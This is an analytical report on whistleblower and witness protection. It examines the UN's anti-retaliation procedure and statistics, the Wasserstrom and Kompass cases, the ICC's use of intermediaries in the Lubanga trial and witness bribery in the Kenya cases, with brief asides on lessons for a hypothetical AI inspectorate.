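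Retaliation means any action harming someone's job or working conditions that is taken, recommended or threatened to punish, intimidate or injure them for engaging in a protected activity. A dismissal or the threat of a bad appraisal could qualify.

The UN protects outsiders much less than its own staff. It may discipline an official who retaliates against a supplier's employee for reporting misconduct, but the employee cannot ask the Ethics Office for a review or a remedy. Many of an AI inspectorate's best sources would also be outsiders. The inspectorate could punish its own staff for retaliation, but it could not make a private laboratory rehire an engineer unless a treaty or national law gave it that power.

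### From warning to remedy

Protection can begin before anyone has retaliated. If a source is at risk, OIOS can warn the Ethics Office, but only with the source's consent. The Ethics Office then discusses the options with that person and, again with their consent, may ask senior managers to monitor their workplace.

OIOS made ten of these preventive referrals in 2025. It receives about a thousand reports of misconduct a year, so it makes roughly one referral for every hundred reports. Sources may have a good reason to refuse a referral, because the senior manager who agrees to watch over them has to know who they are and will probably work out why they need protection.

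A person who believes that retaliation has already happened goes through a longer procedure.

| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The source | Whether to ask for protection | Six months after learning of the harm |
| Preliminary review | Ethics Office | Whether there is a prima facie case | 30 days, once it has all the information |
| Investigation | OIOS | What happened and why | 120 days, as a target |
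| Determination | Ethics Office | Whether the administration has disproved retaliation | None |
| Response | Head of department, then the Secretary-General if necessary | Whether to accept the recommended remedy | 30 days each |

Suppose a staff member reports in March that her supervisor steered a contract to a friend. In June the supervisor declines to renew her appointment, citing budget cuts. At the preliminary review, the Ethics Office asks whether she made a protected report and whether there is an initial case that it contributed to the decision. She doesn't have to prove her supervisor's motive, but it would help to show that the supervisor knew about the report and had praised her work in February.

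If she succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the administration, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without her report. This standard lies between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". A planning document from January that listed her post for abolition might meet it. If the evidence makes the budget explanation only 60% likely, the administration has not met the standard, and the Ethics Office will treat the decision as retaliation.

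The administration's second defence is to prove that nobody acted in order to punish, intimidate or injure her. Under the bulletin, either defence is enough. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) describes the test as if the administration had to prove both. That rule would be much better for sources, but the bulletin is the legal text.

While OIOS investigates, the Ethics Office can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the disputed decision, move the source temporarily with their consent, or place them on special leave with full pay. After a finding of retaliation, it can recommend cancelling the decision, reinstating the source or giving them a different supervisor. It can also recommend transferring the person who retaliated and refer them for possible discipline. These measures cannot include extending the contracts of contractors and consultants, although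 losing the next contract may be the retaliation they fear most.

The Ethics Office cannot order any of this. The head of the department decides first, and the Ethics Office can appeal to the Secretary-General if it is dissatisfied. Staff can challenge the administration's response in the UN tribunals if it directly affects their terms of employment.

A source who fails at the preliminary review has 30 days to request a second opinion from the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, which consists of the heads of the UN's ethics offices. The Ethics Office must carry out the alternate chair's recommendations, including any recommendation to open an investigation. Disputes over these recommendations have still arisen, including one of Reilly's 2025 appeals.

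### Five findings of retaliation in 2025

These are the Ethics Office's figures for the last five years. The percentages in the sixth row compare prima facie cases with completed reviews.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| Preventive referrals from OIOS | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Preliminary reviews begun | 37 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 72 |
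| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Share of completed reviews | 9% | 24% | 8% | 22% | 20% |
| Findings of retaliation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Only 72 of the 284 enquiries led to a preliminary review, so the last column should not be read as five successes in 284 complaints. Of the other enquiries, 182 were requests for advice, 20 asked for a second opinion on a case and ten were the referrals from OIOS. The office completed 41 of the 72 reviews during the year, 23 were still open at the end of it, and sources abandoned or withdrew the other eight. The office also completed eight reviews from 2024.

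Across the five years, the office completed 223 reviews and found 39 prima facie cases, or 17%. It made 14 findings of retaliation, which is about 6% of the completed reviews. The true success rate will be slightly higher, because OIOS had not finished investigating all of the 39. (The office's counts also vary a little. The same report gives 278 enquiries for 2025 in one place, and 46 completed reviews for 2024 in another.)

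Even sources who win their cases wait a long time. Three of the five findings in 2025 came from cases that began in 2023, so those sources waited at least a year and possibly more than two. The office met its 30-day limit in every review it completed in 2025, but the limit excludes the time it spends gathering information. The number of reviews still open at the end of the year rose from five to 23.

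### Why so few claims succeed

Many of the claims may be weak. Asking for protection is free, and someone whose contract is about to end may sincerely connect that with a complaint they made two years earlier. A few people may report a manager because they expect a bad decision and want protection from it. This explanation has some support from the second opinions, in which the alternate chair upheld 17 of the Ethics Office's decisions in 2025 and overturned two. But the alternate chair applies the same policy as the Ethics Office, so these results cannot show whether the policy is fair.

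Another possibility is that the threshold is too high in practice, although "contributing factor" sounds easy to satisfy. The source has to make an initial case before OIOS investigates, when the most revealing emails may be in the manager's inbox. The Ethics Office can demand records from any department, but not confidential OIOS files.

Decisions from other parts of the UN suggest that ethics officers disagree about where the threshold lies. UN funds and programmes have their own ethics offices, and the director of the Secretariat's Ethics Office reviews their retaliation decisions as chair of the Ethics Panel. In 2025 the director overturned four of ten decisions, compared with three of 30 in the previous four years. Ten cases are too few to establish a trend, but four sources would have lost if they had accepted the first decision. The fall in the Secretariat's own rate from 24% in 2022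 to 8% in 2023 is weaker evidence, because with so few cases the rate could change that much by chance.

The results of investigations are consistent with either explanation. OIOS delivered ten investigation reports in 2025, and the Ethics Office found retaliation in five of those cases. A lenient first stage would let through many claims that later fail, so a 50% success rate might mean that the first stage also rejects some valid claims. But the administration has the burden of proof after the first stage, so sources should win fairly often even if that stage is working well.

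The third explanation is that the policy is too narrow. Someone can suffer harm for speaking up and still have their claim rejected because they told the wrong person or because the conduct they reported was not misconduct under UN rules. Reilly faced this problem when an ethics reviewer decided that confirming activists' names to China was an authorised practice. Others may never file a claim because the Ethics Office tells them the policy doesn't cover them. They would appear in the table only among the requests for advice.

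The Ethics Office could do much to settle the question by explaining why it rejected 39 claims in 2025. If most failed because the report didn't qualify for protection, the policy is probably too narrow. If most failed because nothing linked the report to the harm, either the claims were weak or the threshold was too high. OIOS could find out which by fully investigating a small random sample of the rejected claims.

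### James Wasserstrom in Kosovo

James Wasserstrom, an American, headed the office that oversaw publicly owned companies for UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported suspected corruption among senior mission officials, according to an article in the Colombo Telegraph. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014) describes what happened after he made the report.

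UNMIK ended Wasserstrom's assignment and closed his office. UNMIK said it had decided to do this in October 2006, before he reported anything. On 24 May 2007, while still at UNMIK, Wasserstrom signed a contract to work for Kosovo's post and telecommunications company and Pristina airport, both of which he was responsible for overseeing. He did not ask the UN beforehand whether the contract created a conflict of interest. UNMIK began an investigation. Officers stopped him at the border and took his passport, searched his car and home, and sealed his office with crime-scene tape. UNMIK also put up posters with his photograph to keep him out of its buildings.

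He complained to the Ethics Office on 3 June 2007. In July it found a prima facie case of retaliation, because UNMIK's actions were out of proportion to his alleged wrongdoing and linked to his cooperation with OIOS. He received special leave with full pay while OIOS investigated. In April 2008 OIOS reported that some of the actions seemed excessive but that it had found no evidence of retaliation. The Ethics Office accepted this finding within two weeks and closed the case.

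Wasserstrom took his case to the Dispute Tribunal, which upheld his complaint in June 2012. It ruled that the Ethics Office had accepted OIOS's conclusion uncritically and had not looked into inconsistencies between the report and its annexes. In March 2013 it awarded him $50,000 for distress and humiliation, and $15,000 in costs because the Secretary-General had repeatedly refused to obey its orders to disclose documents. But it found too little evidence that closing his office or ending his assignment was retaliation, and awarded him nothing for lost earnings.

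Both sides appealed. In June 2014 the Appeals Tribunal ruled by two judges to one that the Dispute Tribunal should not have heard the case. Staff can challenge only administrative decisions with direct legal consequences, and in the majority's view the Ethics Office only makes recommendations. The ruling overturned Wasserstrom's $50,000 award, but all three judges upheld the $15,000 in costs. The case ended without a ruling on whether the UN had retaliated against him.

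Judge Mary Faherty dissented. She argued that a finding of no retaliation has direct consequences, because it ends the complaint and rules out every remedy in the policy. The majority replied that Wasserstrom could have challenged the closure of his office, the end of his assignment and the searches themselves, but had never requested the internal review required before such a challenge. Faherty answered that nothing in the policy required him to request that review before going to the Ethics Office.

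Her argument is more persuasive. The UN had told its staff to take retaliation to the Ethics Office, and Wasserstrom did so within days of the searches. Under the majority's view, he should have pursued a second procedure at the same time in case the first one went wrong. The UN Appeals Tribunal nevertheless stressed again in another 2014 case, *2014-UNAT-475, Gehr*, that the Ethics Office's recommendation had no legal effect. That case concerned a finding of no prima facie case.

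### Anders Kompass and the French soldiers

In May and June 2014, a UN human rights officer and UNICEF staff interviewed six boys near a camp for displaced people in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The boys said that peacekeepers had sexually abused them or other children in exchange for food or small amounts of money. Most of the accused were French soldiers, authorised by the Security Council but not under UN command.

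The officer emailed her interview notes to OHCHR in Geneva, where they reached Anders Kompass, the director of its field operations. In July he told a French diplomat about the allegations and handed over the notes without removing the children's names. He informed the deputy high commissioner on 7 August. France quickly opened an investigation, and for seven months nobody objected to what Kompass had done.

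In March 2015 the High Commissioner, Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, learned that Kompass had provided the notes, and Zeid's deputy asked Kompass to resign. Kompass refused. Zeid then discussed the matter at two meetings with senior officials, including the head of OIOS and the director of the Ethics Office. On 9 April he asked OIOS to investigate, and its head opened an investigation within hours. The UN suspended Kompass on 17 April. The Dispute Tribunal later lifted the suspension, which had lasted about a month, according to Fox News' *Whistleblower cleared in CAfrican Republic sex abuse case*.

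UN officials accused him of breaking the rules by leaving the names in the notes. The charge was serious because he had identified child victims to the government whose soldiers the children had accused. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed an independent panel of three to examine both his conduct and the UN's response to the abuse. The panel reported in December 2015, and the UN published its findings as *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016).

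The panel found that Kompass had acted within his authority. OHCHR's policies and his job description allowed informal contacts with governments, he had told his superiors, and the panel found no sign of a selfish motive. But it criticised him for relying on France's spoken promise to keep the names confidential instead of getting it in writing. He had also told the head of the mission's human rights section that he had passed on the information, but not that he had handed over the notes themselves.

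The panel also pointed out that UN staff did nothing to protect the children when they learned in August 2014 that France had the names. The panel considered it "disingenuous" to call the disclosure misconduct seven months later. The staff's inaction shows that officials had not taken the risk seriously, but not that the risk was small. A better argument for Kompass is that the disclosure worked, because France acted once it had the notes. The human rights officer had told senior French officers about the allegations in May without any confidential details, and they apparently did nothing.

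The panel described the UN's overall response as a "gross institutional failure". Staff passed the allegations from office to office, and nobody checked on the children's safety until May 2015, after the press had reported the story. The UN also took almost a year to let the human rights officer take part in the French proceedings. The panel concluded that three officials had abused their authority:

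- The head of the UN mission in the Central African Republic ignored repeated warnings about the abuse.
- The head of the mission's human rights section deliberately buried the allegations in broader reports about other troops.
- The head of OIOS attended both meetings about Kompass, then ordered the investigation herself and bypassed her office's normal screening.

The panel cleared Zeid of abusing his authority, although it found that he had prejudged Kompass's motives. It reasoned that the officials he approached were senior enough to refuse him. That reasoning seems generous, because the panel had just found that the head of OIOS failed to protect her independence. The panel also cleared the director of the Ethics Office, who had made no decision about Kompass, but it thought she should have left the first meeting and refused to attend the second. Kompass never asked the Ethics Office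 for protection, but if he had, his request would have gone to an official who had already discussed his case with his accuser.

In January 2016, OIOS wrote to Kompass that the evidence "does not substantiate the reported misconduct", according to IBTimes UK's *Anders Kompass*. He resigned that June. VOA's *UN Sex Abuse Whistleblower Resigns* quotes him complaining of "complete impunity" for the officials who had abused their authority, and of the UN's unwillingness to express regret for how it had treated him.

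### What the 2017 policy repaired

The new policy corrects the main fault the Dispute Tribunal found in Wasserstrom's case. The Ethics Office must now independently review OIOS's findings and supporting documents before deciding whether there was retaliation. The 2005 policy required it only to inform the source of the outcome and make recommendations.

Under the 2005 rules, a report had to concern UN staff, which would have excluded the French soldiers. The policy now also protects reports about anyone else whose wrongdoing would clearly harm the UN. But Kompass might still not qualify today, because he went to a government. He gave France the notes about a month after they reached Geneva, so he couldn't have relied on six months without a response. He would have had to show that he feared retaliation or that evidence was likely to disappear. If he had instead argued, as he did in 2015,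 that he was just doing his job, the UN could have replied that he had not reported misconduct.

The January 2017 version of the policy, the United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), also introduced the preventive referrals and the second opinion from the alternate chair. The November revision extended protection to contractors and consultants, allowed for transferring the person who retaliated, and added a yearly policy review.

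In one respect the policy became worse for sources. In 2005 it defined retaliation as any harmful action taken because of a protected report. In 2017 it added the words about punishing, intimidating or injuring the source, and the defence that goes with them. If a manager moved a source to a dull job in another building, believing that this would calm the team, the old definition counted the move as retaliation because the manager would not have made it without the report. Now the administration can defend the move by proving that the manager meant no harm.

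The gap in review that ended Wasserstrom's case also remains. The alternate chair can review a finding that there is no prima facie case, but not a finding of no retaliation after an OIOS investigation. The 2017 bulletin also explicitly bars staff from challenging the Ethics Office's recommendations in the tribunals. A source in Wasserstrom's position today could still contest the original decision, such as a dismissal, but may miss the separate deadlines in the staff rules by waiting for the Ethics Office and OIOS to finish. The simplest fix would be to suspend those deadlines while a retaliation complaint is open.

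The UN relies largely on people with conflicts of interest to judge how to handle them. The director of the Ethics Office decides whether to hand a case to someone else when the director has a conflict. If OIOS has a conflict, the Ethics Office can recommend a different investigator, but the recommendation goes to the Secretary-General. Kompass's accuser was one of the Secretary-General's most senior officials. In a case like his, an automatic transfer to an investigator outside the UN would be safer.

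The hardest problem is that an investigation can itself be a form of retaliation. In October 2015 the Government Accountability Project (2015), which represented Kompass, argued that the inquiry into him was retaliatory and asked the Secretary-General to end it. The policy has no specific rule for retaliatory investigations. The Ethics Office can recommend suspending a retaliatory decision, but the Secretary-General may not forbid an OIOS inquiry within its mandate, so it is unclear whether anyone could halt one. The UN also could not simply ban investigations of people who have reported misconduct. Wasserstrom had agreed to work for two companies he was supposed to oversee, and all the judges in the majority thought his supervisors were right to question this. The UN could instead require that any investigation of a source be approved by someone unconnected with the people the source has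 accused. That person would also check that searches and suspensions are proportionate to the suspected offence.

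## Confidential sources and intermediaries in the ICC's Lubanga case

Judges halted the ICC's first trial twice because prosecutors withheld information to protect people who had helped them. The accused, Thomas Lubanga, led the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC), an armed group in the Ituri region of eastern Congo. Prosecutors charged him with recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting in 2002 and 2003. The judges convicted him in 2012 but rejected the testimony of nearly every witness who claimed to have been a child soldier.

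### Why investigators needed intermediaries

The Prosecutor opened the investigation in June 2004, while militias were still active around Bunia, Ituri's main town. According to the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), the lead investigator, Bernard Lavigne, heard gunfire every evening on his first visit, and bullets hit a colleague's car during a trip to a village. Local people assumed that any foreigner in Bunia worked for the ICC, so a witness who met an investigator openly risked abduction or assault. Lavigne worried less about direct threats from the militias than about neighbours and relatives, who might find out that a witness was cooperating and talk about it.

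Local human rights activists could speak to villagers without surprising anyone. They gave investigators the names of possible witnesses, and some became intermediaries, who find, contact or accompany witnesses for investigators. *Lubanga Judgment* (2012), a commentary by the international women's rights group Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice, reports that prosecutors used seven intermediaries to contact about half of the witnesses who testified against Lubanga. The intermediaries collected witnesses from their homes, arranged discreet meetings, reported threats and illnesses, and helped obtain identity papers.

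The prosecutor's office had no formal procedure for choosing intermediaries. Two or three activists were chosen simply because they quickly offered to find witnesses. Investigators excluded anyone who had taken part in the fighting or committed crimes, and they considered an activist's record of human rights work. They were reluctant to ask others about a candidate because doing so could endanger that person.

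Most intermediaries received only their expenses. If someone had no receipt for a journey, investigators paid a flat rate based on local prices. Three intermediaries eventually became so important that the office gave them contracts. One of them, whom the Court calls Intermediary 316 to conceal his name, earned about $45 a day at one point.

Investigators tried to limit what the intermediaries knew by not explaining the aims of the investigation and by barring them from interviews. But the activists followed the Court's work online, and Intermediary 143 knew that investigators were looking for children who had been under 15. He often picked out children before anyone asked him to. Barring intermediaries from interviews also gave investigators no control over what an intermediary told a witness on the way there.

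The fear of exposing witnesses also limited the checks on their stories. Investigators generally avoided the witnesses' families and schools, and did not ask village chiefs about child soldiers. Lavigne wanted a forensic expert to estimate the children's ages from the start, but senior officials thought the children's own statements were enough.

### The secret documents and the 2008 halt

The Rome Statute requires prosecutors to give the defence any evidence that suggests the accused is innocent or less guilty, or that weakens the credibility of the prosecution's evidence. If it is unclear whether evidence qualifies, the judges decide. Without this rule, someone could go to prison on the word of a witness whom the prosecutors had good reason to distrust. The World Bank may withhold some evidence from a firm it accuses, but a court needs a stricter rule because it can imprison people.

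Article 54(3)(e) of the Statute also lets the Prosecutor promise to keep documents secret, but only if the Prosecutor obtained them "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *The ICC Stays Lubanga's Prosecution*, 2008). For example, if a confidential UN report named a militia's training camp, investigators could use it to find a former guard and present the guard's testimony in court while keeping the report secret.

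The prosecutors in the Lubanga case used the confidentiality rule much more broadly. The UN gave them general material under a promise of secrecy, and they later selected what to use at trial. According to the ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), they held more than 200 items that might help the defence but could not be handed over. The UN had refused permission for 156 of these. Some of the withheld material indicated that Lubanga had tried to demobilise child soldiers, had too little control over the people who committed the crimes, or had acted under duress.

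The prosecutors argued that none of the confidential documents would affect the verdict, and that they could not have started the investigation without the UN's confidential help. The UN had staff in the field to protect, so the argument about its help was serious. But the judges could not check the claim about the verdict because they had received only 32 of the documents, all redacted.

On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to open, the trial judges halted the case, calling the prosecutors' use of the secrecy rule "a wholesale and serious abuse". The appeals judges upheld the halt that October in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008). They ruled that trial judges must see any confidential material that might help the accused, but cannot order prosecutors to show it to the defence unless the provider agrees. By then the providers had agreed to give the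 judges full access. The halt lasted five months, and the trial began in January 2009.

The appeal ruling protects whoever supplied a document, but prosecutors who keep their promise of confidentiality can lose their case. The trial judges had already said in 2007 that the prosecution would have to withdraw any charge on which the undisclosed material could materially affect the verdict. Before accepting a document, an investigator who expects a case to reach court should therefore settle whether judges may see it and what will happen if it favours the accused.

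### Intermediary 143 and the 2010 halt

The first prosecution witness said he had been a child soldier, then withdrew his testimony and said that an intermediary had told him what to say. Other witnesses made similar accusations. In May 2010 the judges ordered prosecutors to call two intermediaries, 316 and 321, to testify. They also ordered prosecutors to tell the defence who Intermediary 143 was, once he had protection.

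The defence needed Intermediary 143's name to make its own inquiries, such as asking people in Bunia what he had offered the children. He had also been in contact with the other two intermediaries. The defence said it could not continue cross-examining Intermediary 321 without knowing who Intermediary 143 was (International Justice Monitor, 2010).

By 7 July the judges had ordered prosecutors three times to disclose the man's name. According to Human Rights Watch, prosecutors replied that his life might be at risk without protective measures, and asked for more time or a pause in the trial while they consulted the Court's witness protection experts. They did not disclose the name, and on 8 July the judges halted the trial. The ICC's *Trial Chamber I orders stay of proceedings* (2010) announced that a fair trial was no longer possible.

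The prosecutors had reason to fear for him, because people in Ituri who helped the Court could be in danger. But the judges had ordered them to tell only the defence who he was. *New twists in Lubanga trial*, a blog post from that September, notes that the judges and the Court's witness protection unit thought this limited disclosure would not add to the danger. If prosecutors could overrule the judges whenever they feared for a helper, nobody outside their office could check what that helper had done.

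The prosecutors later offered to disclose the name. The ICC appeals judges held that a trial court facing such a refusal should, where possible, impose sanctions and allow time for those sanctions to work before halting a trial. The case resumed after three months.

### What the judges found in 2012

The judges examined four intermediaries in detail.

| Intermediary | Work for prosecutors | Judges' conclusion |
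|---|---|---|
| 143 | 2005 to 2010, under renewed contracts | A risk that he persuaded, encouraged or helped witnesses to lie |
| 316 | 2005 to 2008, partly under contract | Strong reasons to believe that he persuaded witnesses to lie |
| 321 | From January 2007 | A real possibility that he encouraged and helped witnesses to lie |
| 31 | 2005 to at least 2008 | Not enough evidence that he influenced anyone |

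These conclusions do not prove that anyone coached a witness. The judges had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the children's accounts were accurate on the points that mattered, so a real possibility of coaching was enough for them to reject the testimony. They accepted that many of these witnesses might have told the truth about serving in an armed group but lied about their age, their name or which group it was.

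Intermediary 143 introduced four of the alleged child soldiers who testified. One of them said in court that he was born in 1987, while electoral records gave 1986 and his birth certificate gave 1990. He said the UPC took him in early 2003, when he would have been 16 or 17 by the electoral records but 12 or 13 by the certificate. The charges covered recruitment only of children under 15. Intermediary 143 had supplied birth certificates for all four witnesses, so prosecutors were relying on the same man for the witnesses and for documents meant to confirm their ages. Another of the four had written place names on his jeans before his first interview and later used them in his statement. He told the court he had done it for the "pleasure of it".

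Intermediary 316 had worked for Congo's intelligence service and told the court that he had always stayed loyal to the government. This was a serious conflict of interest, because the government had referred the situation to the ICC and was likely to be hostile to Lubanga. Investigators knew about his background and considered it useful. He also gave them false information, saying that Congolese officials had questioned three children who might become witnesses and that at least two had fled Bunia. Investigators discovered that the children had not fled and asked Intermediary 143 to look into the story. Intermediary 143 said nobody had threatened the children, but the two men's accounts differed so much that an internal report in February 2006 questioned the credibility of both. A senior official decided to keep them anyway.

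One of those three children later testified in another ICC trial that Intermediary 316's assistant had encouraged him to lie. Intermediary 316 told prosecutors in 2008 that rebels had murdered this assistant, but prosecutors later confirmed that the assistant was alive.

Intermediary 321 arranged meetings between investigators and children. According to Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice, eight of the 11 children whom an investigator met through him in 2007 were not on the list that the prosecutor's office had given him. A defence witness said that Intermediary 321 had promised children schooling and money, and had told the witness to pose as a relative of one of them.

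There are other possible explanations for the false testimony. People in Bunia had heard that the Court might relocate threatened witnesses, and some saw this as a chance to get free housing. UN agencies had also received reports of people posing as child soldiers to join a reintegration programme. The intermediaries' accusers had motives too. The defence witness who accused Intermediary 321 admitted that he had lied to investigators for money and then tried to sell his testimony to Lubanga's side. The judges did not rely on his word alone. For Intermediary 143, they gave most weight to the fact that all four witnesses were unreliable and that he was their common contact.

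The judges refused to rely on the accounts of nine alleged child soldiers. They blamed the prosecution's "negligence" in failing to check the evidence properly, and ruled that prosecutors should not have delegated their investigative work to intermediaries, even in such dangerous conditions. Six prosecution witnesses, including the father of one of the alleged child soldiers, also lost the right to take part in the case as victims. Some of them may have been real victims whom an adult had persuaded to change their stories.

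The judges passed their findings on Intermediaries 143, 316 and 321 to the Prosecutor, because giving false evidence or helping others to do so is a crime under the Rome Statute. The office that had hired the three men was therefore responsible for investigating them. The judges told the Prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest, but the Court's rules let the Prosecutor decide whether to investigate.

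### Why the judges still convicted Lubanga

Prosecutors had to prove that the UPC recruited children under 15 and that Lubanga was responsible. They had presented the nine witnesses as examples of how this happened, but the judges could reject all nine and still find that other children had served.

The judges accepted the testimony of a former UPC soldier who was over 15 when he joined, although he had been in contact with Intermediary 316. They also relied on video recordings made years before any coaching by intermediaries. One of the nine rejected witnesses had commented on some of the recordings in court, and the judges accepted that part of her evidence. The documents they considered included logbooks from a demobilisation centre, a record of radio messages and a letter from the UPC's education secretary to one of its commanders. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice suggested that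 the lack of credible child witnesses may have led the judges to rely more on such material.

Lubanga received 14 years in prison, including the six he had already spent in detention.

### The 2014 guidelines

In March 2014, two years after the judgment, the ICC adopted guidelines that set common rules across the Court for selecting, supporting and protecting intermediaries. The accompanying *Model Contract for Intermediaries* (2014) covers organisations as well as individuals, and lawyers who appear before the Court can also use it. In the Lubanga investigation, by contrast, intermediaries often worked for long periods without a contract.

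A contract clarifies an intermediary's duties but does not ensure that the person carries them out honestly. Intermediary 143 had contracts for about five years. The Court's member states seem to have recognised that written rules were not enough. According to the ICC's *Court's Progress Report on Working Group on Intermediaries* (2015), they asked the Court to monitor its use of intermediaries in order to protect the judicial process and the rights of the accused.

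It is hard to tell whether practice improved, because the best-known disputes concern investigations that began before 2014. E-International Relations' *Towards Mature Justice* notes that the ICC acquitted another Congolese militia leader, Mathieu Ngudjolo, in 2012, partly because the judges found child soldier witnesses unreliable. In the case against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, the defence also accused intermediaries of misconduct. A fair test would need an investigation that began after the guidelines took effect and in which judges examined how intermediaries had found and prepared the witnesses.

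### What a go-between hides

An intermediary keeps investigators away from a witness's home, which hides the witness from the people under investigation. It also means that investigators do not see how the intermediary chose the witness, what the two discussed or whether anyone promised money. Giving the intermediary more control over access to the witness may make the witness safer, but it also makes coaching harder to detect.

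Using one intermediary for many witnesses makes this problem worse. Similar stories from four witnesses add little corroboration if all four came through Intermediary 143, just as several tips add little if they all repeat one rumour.

Some checks would have added little danger. Investigators could have asked each child in private who had approached them, what that person had said and what the child expected to receive. They could have obtained documents from someone other than the intermediary who introduced the witness. Lavigne thought electoral records did not cover the children, but the defence produced records for four of the alleged child soldiers. Lawyers for some of these witnesses disputed the records' accuracy. Even so, prosecutors could have asked about the conflicting birth dates before calling the witnesses to testify.

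An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if an engineer on a secret government project would speak only through a lawyer or a campaign group. The intermediary could set up a two-way anonymous channel and then withdraw. The inspectorate could question the engineer directly without learning their name, and check the answers against purchase records or computer logs that the intermediary had not supplied.

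## Witness interference in the ICC's Kenya cases

The ICC charged six Kenyans over the violence that followed the country's December 2007 election, and convicted none of them. Judges found that people had improperly pressed prosecution witnesses to take back what they had told investigators. This differed from the Lubanga case, where judges suspected go-betweens of persuading witnesses to lie for the prosecution.

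According to the ICC's *Decision on Defence Applications for Judgments of Acquittal* (2016), the prosecution and defence agreed that about 1,000 people had died and more than 300,000 had fled their homes. In March 2010 judges authorised then-Prosecutor Luis Moreno Ocampo to investigate. He brought two cases, one for each side of the violence. The first concerned attacks on Kikuyu people and others whom the attackers believed to support the governing party, and the second concerned reprisals.

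| Suspect | Position | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| William Ruto | Politician; deputy president from 2013 | Judges ended the trial without an acquittal, April 2016 |
| Joshua arap Sang | Radio journalist | The same |
| Henry Kosgey | Politician and former minister | Judges refused to send the case to trial, January 2012 |
| Uhuru Kenyatta | Politician; president from 2013 | Prosecutor withdrew the charges, December 2014 |
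| Francis Muthaura | Head of the civil service | Prosecutor withdrew the charges, March 2013 |
| Mohammed Hussein Ali | Police chief during the violence | Judges refused to send the case to trial, January 2012 |

Kenyatta and Ruto had been on opposite sides in 2007, but they ran for office together and won in March 2013. Witnesses now had to testify against the president and deputy president of the country where their families lived. Prosecutors also needed documents from the government the two men led.

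### The cases against Muthaura and Kenyatta

Prosecutors dropped the case against Muthaura in the month of the election after a key witness said he had lied in an earlier statement, according to Capital FM (2014). In December 2013 Fatou Bensouda, who had succeeded Moreno Ocampo as Prosecutor, asked for a delay to Kenyatta's trial because a witness in that case had also recanted.

The judges moved the trial to October 2014 and ordered Kenya to hand over evidence prosecutors had requested two years earlier, including Kenyatta's financial records. The records could have helped show whether he had financed attackers, as prosecutors alleged, without relying on a witness who might change their story.

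Kenya did not give prosecutors everything they wanted. In December 2014 the judges refused to postpone the trial again, and Bensouda withdrew the charges. The Standard reported that she could bring them again if she found enough evidence. According to Journalists for Justice, she complained that key witnesses had been killed, bribed or intimidated, or had gone missing. Fergal Gaynor, who represented more than 2,000 victims in the case, also blamed the state for obstructing access to documents.

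The trial judges agreed that Kenya had fallen short of cooperating in good faith, but at first chose not to report it to the Court's member states. Bensouda appealed, and in August 2015 the appeals judges told them to reconsider. In September 2016 the trial judges formally found that Kenya had failed to meet its obligations and referred the matter to the member states. Kenyatta's case had ended almost two years earlier, so the finding came too late to help prosecutors obtain the records for a trial.

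### Bribes, threats and exposure

The trial of Ruto and Sang opened on 10 September 2013. Prosecutors said that five witnesses were unwilling to testify, at least for the moment. Later they reported that nine had withdrawn or broken off contact. One of the nine eventually agreed to testify, but the other eight never appeared.

Other witnesses came to court and recanted. Journalists for Justice reported that Bensouda asked the judges to accept earlier statements from 16 witnesses who had recanted or refused to testify. Some of the nine may be among these 16, so adding the two figures would probably overstate the number of witnesses lost.

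Kenyan newspapers reported in 2011 that hackers had stolen witnesses' emails and that families had received threats. When the first witness testified in 2013, people published online what they believed to be witnesses' identities.

The most detailed account of the bribery is the ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Paul Gicheru* (2021). Gicheru was a Kenyan lawyer who practiced in Eldoret. The judge had to decide only whether there were "substantial grounds to believe" the allegations, a standard that is enough to send a case to trial but not to convict.

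According to her findings, someone took a witness known as P-0397 to meet Gicheru in April 2013. Gicheru asked how much he wanted in return for withdrawing. P-0397 asked for 10 million Kenyan shillings, and they settled on 5 million, then worth about €45,000. He received 1 million in two cash instalments. Gicheru warned him not to put the money in a bank, where the ICC might trace it, but he deposited most of it because he feared robbery. His bank records later supported his story.

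In May P-0397 signed an affidavit withdrawing as a witness. In December Gicheru accused him of still being in touch with the Court and became aggressive, and P-0397 began to fear for his life. He contacted prosecutors the next month and told them about the payments, but they were never able to call him at Ruto's trial.

Another witness, P-0516, said that he and P-0397 could not refuse the money because "these people might come after" them. The judge found that Gicheru offered 800,000 shillings to P-0516 and paid him at least 500,000. In September 2014 P-0516 testified that his original statement was false, that he did not know Gicheru and that nobody had paid him to withdraw. He later told investigators that Gicheru had paid him. The judge relied only on parts of his account because he had repeatedly changed his story and admitted lying during the interview itself.

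Some witnesses also became recruiters for the scheme. P-0397 heard that he could earn more by finding others and introduced P-0516 to Gicheru, but he never received the promised fee. Between April and September 2013, several people, including other witnesses, tried to persuade P-0613 to withdraw, some competing to reach her first. She refused and testified in June 2014.

### Why moving witnesses was not enough

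The Court's unit for protecting victims and witnesses is separate from the prosecutor's office. Judges can let a witness testify under a number, with a disguised face and voice, or in a closed session. IWPR's *ICC Witness Tells of Bribe to Incriminate Ruto*, for example, describes a witness known only as P-0637 who spoke by video link from an undisclosed place. If the danger is serious enough, the Court can relocate witnesses and close relatives within their own country or to another state that agrees to accept them.

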